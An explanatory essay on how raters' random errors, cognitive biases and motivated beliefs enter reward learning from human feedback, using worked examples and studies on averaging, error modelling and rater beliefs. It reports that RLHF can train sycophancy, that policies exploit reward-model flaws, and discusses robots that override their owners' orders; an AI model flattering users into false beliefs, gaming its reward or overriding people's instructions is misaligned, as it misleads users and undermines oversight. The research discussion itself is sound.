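# How human reasoning errors and motivated belief affect learning values from human feedback

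## How values are learned from human feedback, and how people's errors get in

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what people care about from their choices, ratings or statements. Researchers turned to it because nobody knows how to write down in full what people care about. A programmer can define the score in a video game, but no one has managed to define what makes one reply to a frightened patient better than another. Most people who see two replies side by side can still pick the better one, so developers collect many such judgements and train their systems to match them.

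The people who give feedback make mistakes. They misread, misremember, get tired, and give too much weight to vivid information. They also believe things because the belief is pleasant or because their side holds it. Armstrong (2022) warns that systems which learn from human behaviour may mistake this irrationality for values and optimise for it. Armstrong also warns that a system that has learned how people go wrong can exploit them without giving them anything of value in return.

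Researchers disagree, on both technical and philosophical grounds, about what a value learner should do with these errors. Knowing where human errors enter the learning process makes the dispute easier to follow.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers teach a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, they collect human comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs and is meant to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method later systems followed, used fairly little data: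 about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final adjustment.

In a comparison, a rater (any person whose judgements serve as feedback, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user) sees a prompt and two answers and marks the one they think is better. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a single bit before training. The resulting data doesn't include the rater's reasons. It shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

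To get from these bits to scores, developers need an assumption about how choices relate to value. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this assumption as Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and make fewer random mistakes as the gap in value grows. The formula has an older form, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden strength p and A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^(βr), dividing the top and bottom by p(A) gives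 the logistic formula.

Suppose A is worth one point more than B. With β = 1, a rater picks A with probability logistic(1), or about 73 per cent. That rises to 95 per cent with β = 3 and falls to 50 per cent with β = 0.

Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A, training looks for the reward gap that makes these choices least surprising, where the surprise of a choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. With β = 1, the average surprise is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.58 for a gap of 1, and 0.67 for a gap of 2. The best fit is ln(73/27), or about 0.995. If the designer had fixed β at 2, the same votes would have produced a gap of about 0.5, because choices of this kind determine only the product of β and the gap.

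In practice, a reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. It can score answers that no rater ever saw only by learning features that the preferred answers had in common. Clarity is a useful feature to learn, but the model can also learn to reward agreement with the rater.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and with too little restraint, training produces a language model that exploits the reward model's flaws. The optimisation pressure, λ, is how strongly training pushes towards high reward. (Lambert uses β for the weight of the penalty, so λ is 1 divided by Lambert's β, which is not the rationality parameter.) At the optimum, the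 probability of each answer equals its starting probability times e^(λr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, suppose a model at first gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With λ = 1 it ends up giving A 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the raters' own split. With λ = 3 it gives A 95 per cent of the time.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check. AI judges supply part of the remaining feedback, though Lambert says the share is unknown for the latest models. Preference training still mainly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where there is no known answer to check the rater's judgment against.

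### Where an error goes

The formula allows only for random error. In the example above, a developer who applies it treats the 27 raters' choices of B as random slips. Horter and colleagues object that anyone who fixes a single β for all feedback assumes that departures from value are uniform noise. If the 73 raters who chose A all made the same mistake and the other 27 avoided it, the procedure would still compute a gap of 1 in A's favour. An error that leans the same way each time is systematic, and collecting more data, even from a hundred thousand raters with the same weakness, would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

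Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the system searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and infers a reward, or goal, that would explain it. For example, someone who walks past the nearest café every morning to reach another one two streets away presumably cares about more than distance. Observing them on enough mornings, with different weather, queues and prices, would narrow down what else they care about. Lambert calls reward modelling a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, with the same underlying problem but very different methods in practice.

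But inferring people's values from their actions again depends on how reliably they pursue what they value. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of someone who promised to clean the house but can't resist going to a party when a friend invites them at the last minute. The choice could reflect a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thinks telling the two apart is difficult and perhaps impossible in general, though some biases follow a pattern regular enough for a learner to use.

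### What "preference" can mean

One of those regular patterns is time inconsistency, in which people want one thing for their future selves and another when the moment arrives. In another example from Davey, most people will say at bedtime that they value getting up early to exercise, which is a stated preference. In the morning it is cold and dark and they stay in bed, and this behavior shows their revealed preference. A reflective preference is what a person would prefer with accurate information and careful thought, and it need not match the stated one. Someone who knew how much a short night would spoil the following day might, on reflection, prefer to stay in bed.

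A rater's click has features of both revealed and stated preferences. An economist could count it as a revealed preference because it is a choice. But the rater gives up almost nothing by making it, and a paid annotator never bears the consequences of the answer, so it also resembles a statement. Developers usually want reflective preferences, which no dataset contains.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that alignment methods tend to overlook this gap and treat a system that matches people's preferences as one that matches their values. Horter and colleagues address it. They assume that people's expressed preferences may obscure their true ones, and they try to learn the true ones. They concede that letting a language model decide what is true against somebody's explicit feedback is risky because it can become paternalistic. In their defence, they say they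 reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people's judgement goes wrong. This defence is reasonable for textbook biases but weaker where no experiment has settled what counts as a mistake.

### Passive and active irrationality

Passive irrationality is error caused by limited attention, memory, knowledge or calculation, made by someone with no stake in the conclusion. The standard example is the Linda problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

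Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women who fit her description are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probabilities are 5 per cent for bank teller and 4 per cent for feminist bank teller. Yet Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85 per cent of respondents chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge by how well each option fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better. If a developer trained a reward model with β = 1 on these judgements, it would score the wrong answer ln(85/15), or 1.73 points, higher than the right one.

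People who judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have no stake in the answer, and the error seems to become less common with incentives and discussion. In experiments by Charness, Karni and Levin, reported in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, mild incentives lowered the share of people who made it, and letting participants consult one another lowered it dramatically, especially in groups of three. Some researchers doubt that it is an error at all. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* argues that participants know very little about Linda, while the experimenters, who brought her up, might know more. If so, a sensible person could be answering a slightly different question, about which description sounds more like a woman the experimenter has in mind. Even in this case, calling the answer a mistake requires an assumption about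 what the person was trying to do.

Active irrationality is error caused by a person's stake in a conclusion, which biases their reasoning toward reaching or protecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Allison, who believes, against most of the evidence available to her, that her daughter is not having learning difficulties. She misreads the evidence because the belief satisfies a wish or calms a fear. She could probably read the same school reports correctly if they were about a neighbour's child. In the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of such cases, the core conditions are that the belief is false, the person's motives bias how she treats the evidence, this biased treatment produces the belief, and the evidence she has points the other way. She need not intend to deceive herself.

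A motivated belief is one that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or useful. It is ideologically motivated when it serves a group or a cause. Experiments are needed to determine whether motivated beliefs respond to evidence differently from ordinary mistakes.

The difference between passive and active is one of degree. The philosopher David Pears made the same point in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984) about "hot" irrationality, in which wishes distort reasoning, and "cold" irrationality, in which they don't. He held that there are clear examples of each but no sharp line between them. *When three is one*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, examines with some scepticism his general definition of irrationality as "incorrect processing of information in the mind". The review also highlights Pears's claim that bad reasoning need not come from either incompetence or a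 hidden wish, because human reasoning has biases of its own, such as giving too much weight to evidence that is conspicuous or easy to remember. A wish can work through such a bias, because people who hope that something is true tend to notice the signs in its favour and later recall those signs.

### The campaigner and the bridge toll

Suppose a resident campaigned for a bridge toll, which was then introduced. She is now comparing two chatbot answers on whether it cut traffic. According to answer A it did, and according to answer B it did not. She prefers A, even though traffic records show that B is correct.

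Perhaps she values something else in A. Answer B might be a wall of figures, or might sneer at the people who wanted the toll, while A explains clearly what the toll was for. In that case she has made no mistake, and a developer who threw out her click as an error would be throwing out a real preference. (It would also be a mistake to conclude that she wants false traffic figures.)

She may instead have misread the records, for example by comparing a summer month with a winter month and mistaking the seasonal dip for an effect of the toll. This is passive irrationality, and she will probably switch to B if someone points out the error.

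She may instead be protecting a belief. She gave up many evenings for this campaign, and if the toll did nothing, those evenings were wasted and her opponents were right. So she wonders whether the counters were working and whether the roadworks that spring spoiled the comparison. She would have wondered about neither if the numbers had supported her. This is active irrationality, and showing her the records again may do little to change her mind.

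She may also know that the toll failed and pick A to show support for her side. Her belief about traffic is then accurate, so neither kind of irrationality describes it. Her choice shows which side she supports, although the site asked which answer was better.

More than one of these can be true of her at once. Whatever her reason, the reward model gets the same label, A over B, and training widens the gap between r(A) and r(B) by the same amount. If enough other users also choose answers that agree with them, for whatever reasons, the trained model becomes sycophantic. It tends to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when that is false. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy. A rater with no connection to the bridge would have no campaign to defend, but would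 also know less about what the resident wanted from an answer, which matters if she chose A because she valued something else in it.

There are five main views on what a value learner should do with feedback like hers.

1. Errors are noise, so her click is one slip among many, and averaging over enough raters removes it.
2. Psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong, so designers should model the known errors and correct for them.
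3. Behaviour alone cannot tell an error from a value, because, as the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues, one can read any values into what a person does unless one first makes strong assumptions about how rational that person is.
4. Developers should help people to judge better before they give feedback, instead of trying to repair the feedback afterwards.
5. There are no true preferences behind the errors for a learner to recover, a view that goes further than Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values in the first place.

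## The view that errors are noise and averaging removes them

Standard preference training treats errors as noise that averaging removes, mostly without arguing for this view. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that current practice often assumes people's preferences are stable, universal and objective. Some of the older papers acknowledged that feedback was noisy but still tried to extract a single preference from it.

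Those assumptions describe people poorly, but averaging feedback is easier to defend than they suggest. Random errors cancel out when there are enough of them, so a developer doesn't need a theory of how people make mistakes, and nobody at the company has to decide that a user didn't mean what she clicked.

### Why random slips cancel

The mathematics goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. In the theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is right more often than wrong, and none influences another. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

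If three raters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 raters the figure is 75 per cent, and with 101 it is 98 per cent.

Slips also do limited damage to a reward model, even though it doesn't count majorities. Suppose 73 per cent of raters would choose A if nobody misclicked, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1 when β = 1. If one click in ten is a slip, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68 per cent, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.77. A still has the higher reward, as it would at any slip rate below one half.

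Developers seldom collect 101 votes on the same pair of answers, so most of the averaging happens across different pairs. If raters choose the clearer answer in thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to score clarity highly, and the few comparisons where a rater overlooked the clearer answer barely change the result.

### When errors lean the same way

Suppose instead that a quarter of the raters share a belief that makes them choose the wrong answer every time, while the rest are still right 60 per cent of the time. A rater picked at random is now right 45 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.6). The majority of 101 such raters is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a single rater is more reliable than either majority.

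Averaging is safe only if errors are independent and each rater is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue in *Jury Theorems* that these two requirements are in fundamental tension. For example, raters might be right 60 per cent of the time overall because they are right 90 per cent of the time on five questions in every eight and 10 per cent of the time on the other three, which contain a trap. Across the whole set, their errors aren't independent, because they cluster on the trap questions. Within a single question the errors may well be independent, but on the trap questions nearly everyone is wrong. A majority vote of 101 such raters would get almost exactly five questions in eight right, or 62.5 per cent, which is hardly better than one rater alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises,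 but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable survives.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) list biases already known to survey statisticians, including a tendency to agree and a preference for whichever option comes first or last, and point out that such biases are just as strong in very large datasets. A developer can turn some of these biases into noise. If half the raters see A first and half see B first, a preference for the first answer helps both equally. This works only when the error depends on something the developer can randomize, such as the order of the answers. It doesn't remove a preference for confident prose, because raters with that preference will favor the more confident answer in either position.

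How independent are real raters? The best recent measurements concern AI judges, which now supply some of the feedback. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. To convert the judges' correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

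effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Larger panels don't seem to help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) got about two effective votes from 32 judges by the same kind of measure.

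People did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This is encouraging about averaging out careless errors. But the estimate treats the human majority as correct, so it misses any mistake that most people make and is little evidence about shared bias.

Developers also cannot find shared errors by looking for disagreement. Disagreement among judges can reveal ambiguous prompts or one judge's quirks, but a committee cannot by itself identify errors that all its members endorse (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). Correlation between judges makes such errors more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variable behind their answers made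 a unanimous wrong answer about 10,000 times more likely than if they had been independent, though the probability was still only about 5 in 10,000.

Averaging can also remove disagreement that was never an error. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three labels, the 40 per cent who disagree with the majority may have read the sentence differently, and with good reason. Li and colleagues make this point about language tasks, and it applies even more to questions of taste or value.

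### Why a wrong model of error might be worse

Someone who favours averaging can accept all of this and still object to the alternatives. To correct an error, a designer needs a model of how people err, and that model will be partly wrong. If a small flaw in the model can produce a large flaw in the inferred values, correcting for people's errors is risky.

The main study of this risk, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), concerns simple control tasks, not chatbots. The learner watches someone act, assumes a model of how people act on their goals, and picks the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measured the flaw in the model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more.

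Their worst-case result applies when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and who was likely to produce those actions, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

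In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high numbers are worth more. The person behaves just as the learner's model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0 they are enormously drawn to one very thin sliver of numbers. If the sliver is near 1 and the learner sees a choice from it, the learner concludes that the person values high numbers, although the choice is much better evidence that they value low ones. The model's measured error stays tiny because the sliver is so thin and the model is almost perfectly accurate everywhere else.

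Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to coincide with the very actions the learner happened to see. Their second theorem rules these cases out with a condition named strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, a person who has come to prefer it never switches back. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't start choosing vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition,

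expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and behaviour

where c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the flaw in the model halves the ceiling on the error.

The experiments agreed with the second theorem. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small flaws in the learner's model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from an ideal pilot towards how these people really flew, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. This supports modelling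 people's errors, but the researchers could tell a piloting error from a different goal because they knew where the pad was, and a value learner doesn't know the goal in advance.

These results don't adequately support the averaging view. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people are worth building. Assuming random noise is also a model of people, so the worst case applies to it too. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the learner's inferences were much worse when it assumed Boltzmann rationality about simulated people with other biases. For instance, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a bigger one further off, and the learner infers that they don't value the bigger one much.

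Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about models in general. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the plain distance between rewards. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a large distance without changing which behaviour is best, while two tiny rewards can be very close and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders. Using a distance that tracks the ranking of behaviours, they found that even a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. A wrong value of β, however, doesn't change the ranking, so if people's errors really are Boltzmann noise, a developer can get the amount of noise wrong and still learn what people prefer.

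More recent evidence on whether it helps to model the annotators is mixed. Kohli also tried estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement and weighting the votes accordingly. On one dataset this was right 70.7 per cent of the time, against 72.0 per cent for a plain majority vote, because such methods can misjudge error rates when judges make the same mistakes. On another it did slightly better, with 89.5 per cent against 88.7. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies annotators whose job is to check AI output and who may not bother. It reports that even an imperfect model of their incentives gave more precise estimates than taking their labels as given.

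### When obeying beats interpreting

A more practical argument for taking people at their word comes from robotics. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. One follows every order. The other uses the orders so far to infer what the person wants and acts on that estimate, even if that means disobeying.

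Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot, which interprets orders, has a correct model of the person, the best version of it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot in every round. They also proved that the two behave identically only if the person never gives a bad order. An owner who insists on obedience can therefore get worse results. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

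The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model included too few of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still eventually did better than one that always obeyed. The same problem could arise with chatbots if a developer's model of a good answer covered accuracy and length but not kindness. A rater who picked the kinder of two answers would look careless, and the developer would override a good judgement as if it were an error.

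Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys a first batch of orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether its model can account for each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the long run they want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until the models are better they advise designers to "err on the side of obedience".

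This is good advice for a robot that takes one order at a time, because obeying a bad order usually leads to only one bad action. But a reward model generalises from preference labels to answers that no rater has seen, so if a developer defers to a mistaken rater, the trained model may repeat the mistake in conversations with other people.

### The campaigner's label

On this view, the developer keeps the toll campaigner's label of A over B and gives it the same weight as any other. The developer doesn't have to work out whether she misread the traffic records, was protecting her belief, or found A clearer. If she found A clearer, the reward model is trained on an accurate record of what she wanted. If she misread a seasonal dip, other people will misread other things in other directions, and averaging will cancel out her error.

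The effect of her loyalty to the campaign might average out too. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the toll each compare an answer that says it worked with one that says it failed, and everyone chooses the answer that favours their side. "It worked" wins 100 times and loses 100 times, so these comparisons don't train the reward model to favour either claim about traffic.

But the answer that agrees with the person asking has won all 200 times. If people's messages reveal which side they are on, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and recruiting another thousand supporters and opponents would only strengthen that pattern. Training may then amplify the bias toward agreement, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues.

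## The view that known errors should be modelled and corrected

Averaging cannot remove an error that most raters share, but a designer who knows about the error can allow for it, much as people go on using bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy. Psychologists have described many errors whose direction is predictable. On this view, designers should model how someone with given values and errors would behave, then use that model to infer people's values from what they do.

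### Working backwards from a detour

The planner is the process that turns a person's values into behaviour, errors included. Under Boltzmann rationality the planner is simple: people mostly pick the better option and sometimes slip. A designer can replace it with a planner that has more specific weaknesses and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(values, errors | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, errors) × P(values, errors)

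The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible a combination of values and errors was before the learner saw anything. The term before it is how likely someone with that combination would be to behave as the observed person did. The learner multiplies the two for every combination it considers, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early system of this kind for a small simulated town. The town has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop, and Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path to the cafe, but it passes the farther doughnut branch, and she stops there and eats doughnuts.

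If Alice simply wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. A learner that allows only for random slips has to write off part of her route as a slip. Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark a reward down steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. The value of a reward is multiplied by

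1/(1 + kd)

where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as only 55. But $100 in 30 days counts as 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as 3.44. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the day comes.

Alice's preferences can reverse in the same way. Suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 10 to her, doughnuts are worth 4, k = 1, and delays are measured in steps. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps away, the farther one is four, and the cafe is six. At the start, the cafe counts as 10/7, or 1.43, and the nearer doughnuts as 4/4, or 1, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the farther branch, the doughnuts count as the full 4, while the cafe, still two steps away, counts as 10/3, or 3.33, so she goes in for doughnuts.

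With these distances, Alice behaves this way whenever the cafe is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as doughnuts. If it were worth less, she would go straight to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the doughnuts to the cafe. So a learner that sees her eat only doughnuts can still conclude that she values the cafe more.

Alice is naive, meaning she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. If Beth's detour is eight steps long, the cafe is still worth 10/9, or about 1.11, to her, which is more than the nearer doughnuts are worth.

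A false belief would change the conclusion about Alice. If she had never heard of the nearer branch, she could have wanted doughnuts all along. Suppose the learner starts out 80 per cent sure that she prefers doughnuts and knows about the nearer branch. It gives a 10 per cent chance that she prefers the cafe but yields to temptation, and a 10 per cent chance that she prefers doughnuts but doesn't know about the nearer branch. She would have a 5 per cent chance of taking the route she took under the first explanation, and an 80 per cent chance under either of the others. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the route gives 0.04, 0.08 and 0.08, or 20, 40 and 40 per cent after rescaling, so the learner's confidence that she prefers the cafe rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If it then finds out that she lives next door to the nearer branch, it can rule out the false belief, and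 its confidence in the cafe rises to 67 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to Beth if her detour passes a closed noodle shop. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, we can't infer from the walk whether she likes them.

To check whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In one experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two outings out of three and, on the other, make a detour to the cafe like Beth's. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so. A model that left out temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. The agreement is encouraging, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Their guesses are also an odd standard for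 a system that is supposed to correct for human error, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority.

Their other experiments show that people's explanations depend heavily on background knowledge. The 120 people who knew that Alice or Beth was well informed, and who had seen earlier trips to the cafe, rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, gave false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation.

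Evans told Davey that AI systems should eventually understand when people are making biased decisions and help them pursue their long-term preferences, even though the advice will sometimes look wrong at first. Davey's example is an anxious driver on the way to a first date who rejects a slightly longer, stress-free route. The driver may be making a mistake, or may care more about being on time.

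### Learning the error from data

Designers can also model the wrong error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that explains every error by hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

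Shah and colleagues tried to learn the error instead of assuming it. They simulated people with various weaknesses, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids in search of rewards. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known goals to imitate how the simulated person turned goals into moves. Then, for 1,000 new examples, they searched for the goals that would make the network produce the observed moves. They scored each set of inferred goals by how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing those goals perfectly.

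On average this method earned 89.5 per cent of the available reward. The same network earned 79.7 per cent when the researchers trained it to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 per cent when they trained it to assume perfect planning. So learning the error helped, but the neural network approximated a planner imperfectly. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learned planner. But the exact algorithm recovered less than 9 per cent when the simulated person made random mistakes.

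This method needs examples where the designer already knows what the person wants. Shah and colleagues also tried learning goals and errors together, without any known goals. This worked if they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly competent unless the data show otherwise. With that starting point it earned about 86 per cent, and without it 2.6 per cent. Yet when the simulated people were perfect planners, the version without it was better at predicting moves in new grids, with 72 per cent accuracy against 64. The goals and errors it had learned fitted the behaviour well together, but had almost nothing to do with what the simulated people wanted.

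### Errors can be informative

Modelling an error can sometimes do more than repair the damage that the error does. Simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan in *Human irrationality* showed that a learner with the right model of someone's error can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

Random slips can show how strong a person's preference is. A perfectly rational person chooses tea every time, whether they like it slightly more than coffee or can't stand coffee. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks tea 73 per cent of the time if they value it one point more than coffee, and 95 per cent of the time if they value it three points more. Chan, Critch and Dragan proved that in some cases a rational person's choices carry no information about which of many possible rewards they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify the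 reward exactly.

Systematic errors can also help a learner infer what a person values. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared a great deal, they tried to overtake and went off the road. The learner had to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had, so it could gain at most 1.39 units of information (the natural logarithm of 4). It gained 0.70 from the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.004 from the one who planned seven.

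These gains depend on having the right model. With the wrong one, a learner can do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But the model may not need to be exact. In many of the simulations, a learner that modelled the right kind of error but at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness helped.

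All the people in this study were simulated because the researchers had no independent record of what real people valued. Without one, they couldn't have checked whether the inferences were right, a problem that affects the whole approach.

### What raters believe about the AI

More recent work examines raters' mistaken beliefs about the AI system, which matter directly for RLHF. A rater can have sensible values and reason soundly but still be wrong about what the system can do or what it has just done.

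Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model raters as judging an action by what would follow if the AI behaved as the raters imagine it will. They give the example of two recordings of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from the edge. A rater who assumes that the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road because it is quicker. If the trained car learns that preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

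They also proved a limit on the damage in a simplified setting, where preferences contain no noise and the trained system obeys all of them. Suppose that the rater's estimate of how well things will go after one particular action is off by δ from the ideal belief, the one that would lead to the best trained system. Then the loss in total expected reward is at most

δ/(1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 costs at most 10. If γ = 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, the ceiling is 100.

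The researchers then trained an agent in a small grid with cliffs, using simulated raters with different beliefs about how often it would move at random. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 with raters who correctly expected this and 3.47 with raters who expected random moves half the time. When it did move at random half the time, raters with the correct belief produced the best return, −7.36. Raters who expected no random moves produced −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. The correct belief didn't always produce the best return, however. When a tenth of the moves were random, raters who expected none produced 3.11, while those with the correct belief produced 1.47.

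Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's ratings depend on what they believe about the AI. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, another watched a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one car in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about an AI influence ratings, but a poor guide to the size of that influence in ordinary data collection.

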